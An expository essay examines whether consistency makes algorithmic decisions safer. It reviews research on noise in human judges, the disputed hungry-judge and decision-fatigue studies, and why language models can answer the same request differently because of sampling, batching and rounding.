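# Consistency as a safety argument for algorithmic decisions, and when models fail to be consistent

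## The argument that consistent decisions are safer decisions

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make or recommend decisions about people or things. Banks use it to approve loans, hospitals to sort patients, and tax offices to pick returns for audit. Supporters usually mention speed and cost, but they also argue that it makes decisions more consistent, meaning that similar evidence leads to similar decisions. They say a person who sees the same evidence twice may decide differently the second time, while a computer will not. A decider that treats similar cases alike seems less likely to do harm.

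Psychologists first made this argument for simple scoring formulas. Others have since extended it to neural networks, and courts now give consistency as a reason for using language models to draft rulings from case files. Whether the argument still holds for a new kind of model depends on what counts as "the same evidence", which can mean several things.

### Noise, and the case for replacing people

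Much of the vocabulary comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define bias as the average error of a set of judgments, and noise as unwanted variation among judgments that should be the same. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, describes an experiment from the book in which a person tries to time five ten-second laps on a stopwatch without looking at it. The scatter of the laps is noise, and the gap between their average and ten seconds is bias. If every lap is exactly 11 seconds, there is bias but no noise. Laps of 9, 11, 10, 8 and 12 seconds are noisy, but they average ten, so they have no bias.

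Noise can occur between people, as when one judge is lenient and another is harsh. Occasion noise occurs within one person, who judges the same case differently at different times because of fatigue, mood or another factor irrelevant to the case. Andrew Ng, in *Toward More Consistent Decision-Making*, a 2022 letter to readers of an AI newsletter, describes measuring occasion noise in a doctor called Alice. Ng's team computed an "inter-Alice agreement score", which loosely measured how far Alice's diagnoses differed between morning and afternoon. Ng adds that the score reflected the ambiguity of the task more than Alice's competence. A machine that always gives the same answer to an ambiguous case does not make the case less ambiguous.

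In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Tom Relihan reports on an April 2018 conference in New York where Kahneman said that the great advantage of algorithms is that they are free of noise. Kahneman argued that an algorithm given "the same problem twice" will return the same answer, whereas a person might not. Ng similarly writes that a trained neural network, given the same input, "will produce the same output every time". A Georgia Tech news item about research on human-like decision-making draws the same contrast between people and neural networks.

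Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People decide the same evidence differently, from one person to the next and from one occasion to the next.
2. A model decides the same evidence identically.
3. Less variation means less error and less injustice.

By this argument, the model makes safer decisions. Kahneman and Ng talk more about error, cost and unfairness than about safety, but when the decision is a diagnosis or a prison term, those are the harms a safety argument has to address.

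The two halves of the third premise rest on different grounds. For error, Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, describes a finding about clinicians. Researchers ask a clinician to make many predictions, then fit a simple equation to predict the clinician's judgments, not the outcomes themselves. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, even though it uses no information about patients that the clinician did not already use. Kahneman's explanation is that the equation applies the clinician's own way of weighing the evidence more consistently. This is good evidence that noise makes predictions less accurate. It is weaker evidence for machines in general, because this equation is based on the clinician's own judgments, and a model built another way might weigh the evidence worse.

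The part of the argument about injustice can be made without data on outcomes. Ng asks readers to imagine two defendants who committed the same crime in identical circumstances, but one gets three years and the other gets 30 days. Most people would call that unfair without knowing which sentence was right. In *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, Kahneman made a similar point about asylum judges, patent officers, grant reviewers and teachers whose grades shape a student's future.

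People who accept the premises still disagree about how far the conclusion reaches. In the 2019 comment Kahneman advised replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible", arguing that people are so noisy that even a mediocre algorithm can beat them. Where replacement is impossible, he advised, people should imitate an algorithm by following a fixed process. At the New York conference he allowed a human override for emergencies, such as when a bank employee learns that an approved borrower has been arrested for fraud, but he thought that people given a general power to override would use it too often and on bad grounds. *Noise* is milder. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, it does not give up on human deciders and recommends "decision hygiene", or well-defined procedures for people to follow. A reviewer at Econlib, an economics website, thought this understated the book's case.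 If reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave more like machines, the reviewer argued, then machines have the advantage, and loan underwriting should go to computers once the data are good enough.

### Where courts and companies use the argument

Courts in Brazil and China already cite consistency as a purpose of their AI systems. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes several of these systems. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, its highest court for non-constitutional matters, introduced Logos, which helps to draft rulings, with the aim of making decisions faster and more uniform. The same court uses Athos to group appeals that raise similar legal questions, and the labour courts have ChatJT, which helps judges to write rulings in line with precedent. However, Brazil's rules require a judge to make the decision and forbid rulings based on AI output alone. Brazil's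 version of the argument is therefore weaker than Kahneman's, because AI may make the drafts more consistent, but the final rulings are still subject to the usual noise in human judgment.

China's Same Type Case Reference system, introduced in 2015, searches past judgments for comparable cases and can suggest an outcome or calculate an expected sentence. Accountability rules require judges to decide in line with the earlier cases. Ferrari and colleagues note that part of the purpose is to supervise ordinary judges and narrow their discretion, so uniformity serves control as well as fairness. Shanghai's System 206 is meant to standardise evidence and reduce inconsistency in criminal cases, but studies found that its benefits were uneven and that it was used mostly in simple, high-volume cases.

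American courts have been more cautious and have mostly run pilots. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that algorithms in some states recommend criminal sentences but do not determine them. They also quote the British barrister Lord Pannick, who wondered whether a computer programme might promote consistency in sentencing. In American business, the argument can help people win approval for AI projects. Ng suggests that they compare the algorithm's consistency with that of the humans who make the same decision, since this can strengthen the case for investing.

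### Formulas, classifiers and language models

"A model" in the second premise can be any of three quite different things.

To build a scoring formula, someone chooses a few facts that can be written as numbers and gives each a fixed weight. Scoring a case then means adding up the points and comparing the total with a threshold, which a person can do on paper.

A trained classifier also turns inputs into scores, but a computer sets the weights by adjusting them until the classifier's answers fit a large set of past cases. It might produce one score for "grant" and another for "refuse" and return whichever is larger, as teaching notes from CAIS++, a student AI group at the University of Southern California, explain. A neural network used this way is a classifier with many layers of weights, sometimes with millions or billions of weights in total. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial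 Intelligence* objects that Kahneman and his co-authors treat such models as noiseless because rule-based programs are noiseless, even though nobody wrote the rules that a trained model applies. The objection is right about training but less obviously right about use, because the weights are fixed once training stops and applying them is arithmetic, much as it is for the formula.

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text. The user sends it a prompt, which contains instructions and any material the model is to work on. The model computes a score for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. How it picks depends on a setting called temperature. If, at the point of decision, the model gives "grant" a probability of 60 percent and "refuse" 40 percent at a temperature of 1, it picks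 at random in those proportions, so about four runs in ten end in refusal. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 69 and 31 percent. At zero, the model always picks the top-scoring word, so the answer is "grant".

Ferrari and colleagues describe generative systems as inherently probabilistic, so identical prompts may produce different results. This is in tension with the hope that such systems will make rulings uniform. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences in how a server carries out the arithmetic can remain.

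### One benefit file, decided several times

An invented case helps separate the meanings of "the same evidence". A former warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The file contains an application form, a letter from the family doctor, a specialist's report and a statement from the last employer. The benefit office could use a language model that reads the whole file and answers "grant" or "refuse". Or it could use a formula that gives two points for each daily activity the claimant cannot manage alone, one for each full year the condition has lasted, and three if a specialist confirms the diagnosis. The formula grants the benefit at twelve points or more. This claimant cannot manage four activities alone, has had the condition for two years and has a specialist's confirmation, so the score is 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 and the benefit is granted.

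Suppose the office submits the same file, unchanged, on Monday and again on Tuesday. Determinism means that identical input, under an identical configuration, always gives identical output. The configuration includes the model, its settings, the software and the hardware. (Some regulators and standards have their own definitions.) Repeatability means that the office gets the same decision when it sends the same request again, which it can observe for itself. A system can have one property without the other. A language model that gives different reasons on Tuesday but still grants the benefit is not deterministic, although it has repeated its decision. A system may also be deterministic in a laboratory, while the office, which uses it over the internet and cannot see what hardware is running, gets a grant one day and a refusal the next.

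Now suppose the office scans the documents in another order, so that the specialist's report comes last. Or suppose the doctor's secretary retypes the letter, and "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" becomes "is able to stand for ten minutes at most". The claimant's condition has not changed. A model has stability under rewording if its decision stays the same when the layout, wording or order changes but the evidence does not. Determinism guarantees that the model gives the same decision every time it processes the original file, and the same decision every time it processes the retyped one, but it does not guarantee that the two decisions match. Teaching notes from Imperial College London explain that a computer has to encode text as numbers before a network can process it. Different words give different numbers, so the two files are different inputs to a language model.

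Ng does address this case, separately and more carefully, writing that a trained model given similar inputs will "typically" output similar results. Even if that is true, similar results can mean opposite decisions. Suppose "grant" leads "refuse" by 51 to 49 on the original file and trails by 49 to 51 on the retyped one. The scores have barely changed, but the claimant has lost the benefit. A near-tie is a case like this, where the two leading answers score almost equally.

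Finally, the supplier replaces the model in the spring, and the office submits the original file once more. Version stability means that the decision stays the same after someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. It requires the old function *f₁* and the new function *f₂* to agree on *x*, and they can disagree even if both are deterministic. Sebastian Raschka explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that even retraining the same design produces a different model, because the common software for neural networks starts each training run from random weights by default.

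The second premise therefore means something different each time the office presses the button. An engineer would count only the unchanged file as "the same input". The claimant would say, with some justification, that the back injury was the same throughout, and that a promise of equal treatment has to be about the injury. Kahneman's phrase, "the same problem", can mean either the same file or the same injury.

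The scoring formula is much easier to keep consistent. A claim that scores thirteen points on Monday will score thirteen on Tuesday. The order of the documents cannot affect the total, since each number has its own place in the sum, and neither can the doctor's phrasing once the numbers are entered. Only a new version of the formula can change the result, and anyone with both versions can see why. If the office cuts the specialist's confirmation from three points to one, for example, the total falls to eleven and the claim fails. A trained classifier with fixed numeric inputs shares most of these advantages until someone retrains it.

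But somebody had to read the doctor's letter and count four activities. A clerk who read the retyped version might have counted three, which gives 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 and a refusal. The formula always gives the same result for the same numbers, but some of the human variation it was meant to remove may remain in how the clerk reads the letter. A language model also does the reading, which is much of its appeal, but this means the letter's wording can affect the decision.

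All four properties are distinct from accuracy, which is the share of decisions that are correct. A program that refuses every application, in every version, has all four but is wrong about every person who qualifies. High accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose an old and a new model each decide 900 of 1,000 files correctly. If they are wrong on the same 100 files, the update changes no decisions, but if they are wrong on entirely different files, 200 claimants get a different answer. The flip rate, which is the share of cases decided differently after a change that should not matter, can therefore be anywhere from zero to 20 percent while accuracy stays at 90 percent.

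## How much human judges vary on the same evidence

The first premise of the consistency argument is that different people reach different decisions on the same evidence, and that the same person does so on different occasions. Arguments for algorithms often cite hunger, tiredness and bad moods, which are examples of variation within one person. The evidence for variation between people is much stronger.

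In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the variation further. Level noise is the difference between people's averages. Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains once those averages are taken out. One judge may be hard on fraud and easy on young offenders, for example, while a colleague is the reverse. They count occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. Each component is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, so it is the squares that add up:

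total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

### Several people, one file

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to give several people the same written case, known as a vignette. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) gave federal judges in the north-eastern United States the same background reports and asked them to choose a sentence for each defendant. In an extortion case, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison with a $65,000 fine, and the mildest was three years with no fine. In 1977, William Austin and Thomas Williams gave five fairly minor cases to 47 judges in Virginia. For one burglary, the sentences ranged from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years in prison.

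Ranges like these depend on the two most extreme judges in the group, so they overstate ordinary disagreement. A later survey gives a better measure. *Sentence Decisionmaking*, based on 1979 interviews with 264 federal district judges, found widespread disagreement about the right sentences for hypothetical cases. Kahneman and his co-authors use data from 208 federal judges who each sentenced the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was 7.0 years. Level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, for a total of about 3.4 years (the square root of 2.4² + 2.4²). Two of these judges, chosen at random, would give the same defendant sentences that differed by 3.8 years on average.

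Half of the variance came from differences in the judges' overall severity, and the other half from disagreement about which defendants deserved longer terms. Making the judges equally severe on average would therefore have removed only half of it. The 1979 survey also found that judges do not decide each sentence from scratch, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between them. All these surveys predate the federal sentencing guidelines of the late 1980s, which narrowed judges' choices, so the numbers are a poor guide to American federal courts today. They do show how experienced judges sentenced from the same file when the law left them wide discretion.

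Companies have run similar exercises, which Kahneman calls noise audits. Jason Collins explains the calculation in a blog post also titled *Noise*. If one employee recommends a price of $200 and another $400, the gap is $200 and the average is $300, so the two differ by about 67 percent. The audit averages this figure over every pair of employees. Kahneman and three colleagues audited two financial firms. At the first, the figure ranged from 34 to 62 percent across six kinds of decision and averaged 48 percent. At the second, it ranged from 46 to 70 percent across four kinds of decision and averaged 60 percent. Both firms had expected far less, and experienced staff did not seem any more consistent than others.

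*Noise* reports comparable results for an insurance company. Two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55 percent, and two claims adjusters by 43 percent, when executives had expected about 10 percent. At a gap of 55 percent, one underwriter might quote $8,000 and the next $14,000, and the customer would normally see only one of the quotes. These figures measure differences in amounts and can't be converted into a flip rate for yes-or-no decisions, because two officials can disagree widely about how strong a claim is and still both grant it.

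Vignettes matter here because they guarantee that all the judges had the same evidence, but their answers have no consequences. A judge filling in a survey has no defendant in the room, hears no argument from lawyers and need not worry about an appeal. The judge may therefore take less care, which would make the measured variation between judges too high. But a short written summary also leaves out things that judges might read differently in court, such as how a witness came across, which would make the measured variation too low. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

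### Real cases, dealt out at random

Court records, by contrast, cover decisions with real stakes, but no two cases have the same evidence. Suppose two burglars with the same charge and criminal history received very different sentences. The judges may have weighed similar facts differently, or one burglar may have threatened the householder and the records had no column for that. Even after adjusting for everything in the database, a researcher may be unable to rule out a difference that only the people in the courtroom saw.

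Random assignment avoids part of this problem. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix, so with enough cases, a large gap between two judges' averages must come mostly from the judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American immigration judges who sat in the same courts. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of asylum before one judge and 88 percent before another. These are extremes again, but differences in the applicants' stories could hardly explain a gap that wide.

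Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, used the random assignment of felony cases to judges in Cook County, Illinois, to look for one kind of pattern noise. For each judge, they measured the gap between African American and white defendants in imprisonment rates and sentence lengths. Some judges will show a bigger gap than others by chance, because each hears a limited number of cases. The researchers therefore simulated a court in which race had no influence and compared the variation among its judges with the variation among the real ones. The real judges varied more in the racial gap in imprisonment rates, but not in the gap in sentence lengths.

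Studies of averages can miss a great deal of disagreement. Suppose two judges each send 50 of 100 defendants to prison. If they had heard the same 100 cases, they might have picked the same 50 people or entirely different ones, and the court's records would look the same either way. Random assignment can therefore show that judges differ in severity, or in how they treat a group that the records identify, but it puts only a lower limit on how often they would disagree about an individual. Vignettes measure that disagreement directly. Both methods find large differences between people, so the first claim does not rest on either method alone.

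### One person, the same file twice

To measure occasion noise directly, a researcher has to show an expert the same case twice, far enough apart that the expert has forgotten it. This is the nearest human equivalent of sending a model the same request twice. Collins cites a study in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results on two occasions. The correlation between a pathologist's first and second ratings was 0.63, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. In another study, software developers estimated how much work a project would take, then estimated it again without being told it was a repeat. Their two estimates had a correlation of 0.7 but differed by a median of 71 percent.

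A simple model helps to interpret the pathologists' figure. Suppose each rating is the sum of the pathologist's settled opinion of the biopsy and a random error that is different each time. The correlation between two ratings is then

r = S² / (S² + E²)

where S² is the variance of the settled opinions and E² is the variance of the errors. A correlation of 0.63 means that errors of the moment make up 37 percent of the variance. It does not mean that pathologists changed 37 percent of their diagnoses. The figure also depends on which biopsies they saw, because a set with many obviously mild and obviously severe cases would produce a higher correlation from the same errors.

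Two small studies are not enough to estimate how large occasion noise is in courts or benefit offices, but they do show that it exists among trained people doing their own kind of work. That finding doesn't depend on knowing the cause. The pathologist may have been tired the second time, or may have noticed a different cluster of cells, or the biopsy may have been ambiguous enough to support either rating. Researchers who study fatigue and mood have a harder task because they want to know whether a particular cause pushes decisions in a particular direction, and they usually have to rely on records of cases that were each decided only once.

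### The hungry judges

The best-known study of this kind, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), covers 1,112 parole rulings that eight judges in Israel made over 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards, each with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers, that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions.

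At the start of a session, judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time. The rate then fell steadily to nearly zero and jumped back to about 65 percent after the break. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. Among men with a plan and no earlier prison terms, judges ruled for 52 to 63 percent of those heard in the first three places of a session and 9 to 27 percent of those heard in the last three, depending on time served. Some of these groups were very small.

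Danziger and colleagues suggested that a run of decisions wears judges down, so they fall back on the easiest option, leaving the prisoner where he is. In support, they noted that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). They did not measure fatigue directly, and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. Of 16 parole board members asked about the order of cases, 15 thought it had no connection with the outcome.

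The finding spread quickly. Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, shows how often legal writers bring up hungry judges in response to worries that an algorithm might be biased. They imply that a biased algorithm could hardly be worse than a hungry judge. He objects that this makes the courts look worse than the evidence warrants, and so makes almost any automated replacement look attractive.

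One reason to doubt the effect is its size. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 percent equals a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. Laboratory studies of mental depletion find effects close to zero. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall "into minor chaos every day at 11:45". The effect also looks larger partly because the researchers plotted the first 95 percent of cases in each session. They report in their supplement that with the first 80 percent, the drop is about 45 percentage points.

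Another objection is that the argument holds only if prisoners heard at the end of a session are much like those heard at the beginning. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked with the parole boards and reported that they were not. As Chatziathanasiou summarises their letter, the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners also win less often, so a decline would appear even if the judges never tired. A lawyer with several clients could also present the strongest case first. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation, but they did not say whether it became smaller. They also had data on which prisons the prisoners came from for only five of the 50 days.

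Glöckner's own explanation does not require judges to be tired or cases to arrive in an unusual order. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, takes cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. When the next case looks too long to fit, the judge takes the break early and starts with that case afterwards. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46 percent of unfavourable ones. If 100 cases are waiting and 36 are favourable, as in the Israeli data, the judge could still hear about four favourable cases and 29 unfavourable ones. The approval rate among these is about 13 percent, even though the judge has decided every case correctly. The postponed favourable cases then open the next session, which produces the jump in approvals after the break.

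The simulation assumes that the judge can guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared, but Glöckner thinks the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer could be enough of a clue. Without this foresight, the simulated decline disappeared. It came back only when he both left out the last 5 percent of cases, as the original graph had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. So he showed that planning could produce the pattern, but not that the Israeli judges planned in this way.

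Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed a new set of 804 rulings from the same parole system, made in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The chance of parole again fell with each case since the last break, this time from about 60 percent to about 30. After adjusting for the judge and the features of the case, they found that each later place in the queue lowered the chance by 1.4 percentage points. Later prisoners were less likely to have a lawyer, the factor raised in the critics' letter, and this was the only one of the 12 characteristics checked that changed with the order. Having a lawyer was associated with a chance of parole 18 percentage points higher. The decline persisted when the researchers reweighted the cases so that early and late prisoners had lawyers equally often.

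Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges were putting off long cases until after the break, the first cases of a session should have taken longer than the last, but they did not. Leaving out the first three or the last three cases of each session made the decline smaller but did not remove it. This suggests that time planning does not fully explain the decline. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, though, so the new study is not an independent replication. The two papers also differ on how the cases were ordered. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended mainly on when the lawyers arrived, while the 2025 paper cites officials who say that the prison service set it at random.

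It now looks fairly likely that the order of cases affects decisions in this parole system, though the effect is perhaps half as large as first reported. We still don't know whether fatigue or hunger causes it, and it may not apply elsewhere. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges that found the opposite, with applicants heard earlier in the day less likely to succeed.

### Sleep and hot weather

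Claims about sleep and temperature have held up less well. One much-cited study found that American federal judges gave harsher sentences on "sleepy Mondays", the Mondays after the clocks go forward and people lose an hour's sleep. Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School listed four severe reservations about it. The first, according to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Forget About Getting Proper Sleep; You Will Not Hurt Anyone?* (2017), is that the study looked at only one of at least two ways a sentence can be harsh, and that the other gives the opposite result. If tired judges were simply more punitive, both measures should show harsher sentences.

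The temperature claim came from Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian, who analysed 207,000 decisions by American immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. They found that a day 10°F hotter lowered the asylum grant rate by 1.1 percentage points. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, traced the result to data and coding mistakes and the choice of sample. Correcting the mistakes cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the data to 1990–2019, judges appeared very slightly more generous on hot days. He also found no effect of weather on federal criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

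Heyes and Saberian accepted many of the corrections but maintained that their conclusion stood. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute and sided with Spamann. He concluded that the only viable explanation for the combined evidence was publication bias or some other process that favors striking results over dull ones. In a much larger study, *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions*, Evans and Siminski (2020) applied similar methods to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales and got mostly precise zeros, which rule out all but tiny effects. Even so, Meier and colleagues cited both the sleep study and the temperature study in 2025 as evidence that tired or irritable judges are harsher.

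### Decision fatigue outside the courtroom

If making decisions tires people enough to change their later decisions, the effect should also appear in other demanding jobs. In many studies, researchers have reported that it does. They have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics late in a shift, and that surgeons at one orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40 percent of their first patients for an operation but only 20 percent of their last. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Only two of the 23 articles are about the judiciary, while 13 are about healthcare.

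Most of this research has the same weakness as the parole study. Patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, and a researcher who looks for patterns afterward can usually find one that resembles fatigue. A tired doctor might prescribe more because prescribing is quick, or less because doing nothing is quicker, so either result would seem to be evidence of fatigue.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, from "wait" to "immediately". Before they had access to the data, they published their predictions and exact rules for the analysis. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be on the safe side, and would more often choose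 whatever rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint. The full dataset contained 231,076 calls to 174 nurses.

The most useful comparison came from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and handled about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue and neither controlled the order, so the callers should have been alike. A second test compared calls just before and just after a break. In all four main tests, the data fitted the hypothesis of no difference at least 22 times better than the hypothesis of fatigue.

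In earlier pilot data, Andersson and colleagues had also compared decisions by time of day, a cruder method, and found a pattern that looked like fatigue. They distrusted it because different kinds of patients call at different hours. Many of the positive findings in the literature come from similar comparisons. The Swedish study is the best-designed of these tests, and it found no fatigue effect. However, it cannot exclude a weak effect or an effect in other work, and rating a phone call is very different from deciding whether to release a prisoner.

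It also tested only for changes in one direction. If tired nurses rated some callers too high and an equal number too low, their average would stay the same and a study of averages would find no effect of fatigue, yet a caller's rating would depend more on luck at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Only repeat judgments of the same case can measure this scatter. The failure of the sleep and temperature claims therefore does not contradict the finding that pathologists disagreed with their own earlier judgments, for reasons nobody has identified.

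Different people given the same file often reach very different decisions, and this part of the first premise is well supported. One person's decisions probably also vary from one occasion to the next in most kinds of expert work, though direct measurements are scarce. The claim that hunger, lost sleep or heat drives much of this variation is disputed at best, and for heat it is probably false. Supporters of algorithms can drop that claim and keep the premise, but their reason for expecting a machine to help then changes, because most of the documented noise comes from having many decision-makers who each have their own settled views. A benefit office cannot have one official read every file in the country, but it can send them all to one model. How much that helps depends on whether the model gives the same answer each time.

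## Why the same model can answer the same request differently

The second premise, in its narrowest form, is about an unchanged file, like the one the benefit office sends on Monday and again on Tuesday. A language model may reach a different decision the second time for two reasons, which people often confuse. The software may pick words at random, and the server may do its arithmetic slightly differently from one day to the next.

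The randomness is deliberate. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If "grant" has a probability of 60 percent and "refuse" has 40 percent, a draw below 0.6 gives "grant" and a higher one gives "refuse". An engineer who fixes the seed gets the same draw every time, which can make the choice repeatable.

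But the seed fixes only the draw. If the draw is 0.5995 and the probability of "grant" falls from 60 percent to 59.9 percent, the draw is now above that probability, and the answer changes from "grant" to "refuse". The answer can also change at a temperature of zero, because the scores themselves can change. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a customer's seed does not control the conditions inside someone else's server.

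### How rounding reaches the answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with numbers kept to three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250.

How much gets lost depends on the order of addition. In the same three-digit format, let a = 1000, b = 4 and c = 4:

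(a + b) + c = 1000 + 4 = 1000

a + (b + c) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 both times, so both fours are lost. In the second, the fours are added first to make 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. Real systems keep more digits, which makes the errors far smaller but does not eliminate them. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers that should cancel to exactly zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

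A language model adds up long lists of numbers to work out a score for each possible next token. The order of those additions can depend on how busy the server is. A commercial server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, because the graphics chips that run most language models are most efficient when they do many calculations at once. When the batch is large, each of the chip's processing units can add up a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, some units would sit idle, so the software splits one long sum among several units and adds their subtotals at the end. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

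The benefit file might arrive with forty other requests on Monday and with three on Tuesday. The scores for "grant" and "refuse" then differ slightly between the two days. This almost never changes the answer, because the leading score is far enough ahead. But when the two scores are nearly tied, a small difference can change which one is higher. The model chooses each later token based on the ones before it, so the rest of the text may then change too.

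A model can answer the same request differently because the batch of requests it processes together varies. An unchanged batch will give unchanged outputs. Engineers had usually blamed the way graphics chips run thousands of calculations in parallel. If a chip added the results in whatever order they finished, the total would vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some operations work like this, but says that the ones a language model normally needs to produce text do not. When the company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results matched to the last bit.

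A supplier and a customer, such as a benefit office, can therefore honestly disagree about whether a server is deterministic. The supplier can say it is, because the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. But the office may send one request twice and get two different answers. They disagree about whether "identical input" means one customer's request or everybody's, and the office cannot know or control what other people send.

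### Which cases are exposed

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities change when a model processes the same question in a batch with different other questions. They ran test questions 50 times in each setting, changing the rest of the batch each time, on four small models and four kinds of chip. The raw scores changed by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8.

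The reason lies in how software turns scores into probabilities. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of "grant" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the lead of "grant" over "refuse" in raw score. If d changes by a small amount Δ, then p changes by about p(1 − p)Δ. Take a Δ of 0.02. At a probability of 50 percent, it moves p by half a percentage point, which is enough to reverse a lead of 50.1 to 49.9. At 99 percent, it moves p by about a fiftieth of a point, and "grant" stays far ahead.

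The pattern was much the same on every model and chip, and the shifts grew with batch size. Fu and colleagues tested no model larger than 12 billion weights and always used a single chip, so their results don't show how much larger the effect would be on a big commercial system. Still, their finding suggests that a busy server poses little risk to claimants with clear cases and mainly affects those whose cases are close calls for the model.

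### One question, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab tested how this affects whole answers by sending a large Alibaba model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It collected 1,000 tokens of each answer and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the answers gave Feynman's place of birth, the model wrote "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other eight. Those eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 different texts, so most of the variation must have come from later points where the model rated two tokens almost equally likely. The company then switched to software with batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. With that software,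 all 1,000 answers were identical.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern when they ran 350 ordinary chat requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but rarely for more than a few tokens after it.

A long answer therefore has many more chances to diverge than a one-word decision. But those two answers gave the reader the same fact, because Queens is part of New York City. Measuring how often decisions change requires repeating a task that ends in a decision.

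In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) did this with grader models, which are language models that score or check the outputs of other models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each model judged every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, then ten times at zero.

| Grader model | Runs against the majority verdict, temperature 1 | Runs against the majority verdict, temperature 0 |
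|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan calls these figures flip rates, but they are calculated over runs, and the share of pairs whose verdict ever changed is much higher. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself at least once on 21 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini on 19. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1-mini still did so on seven.

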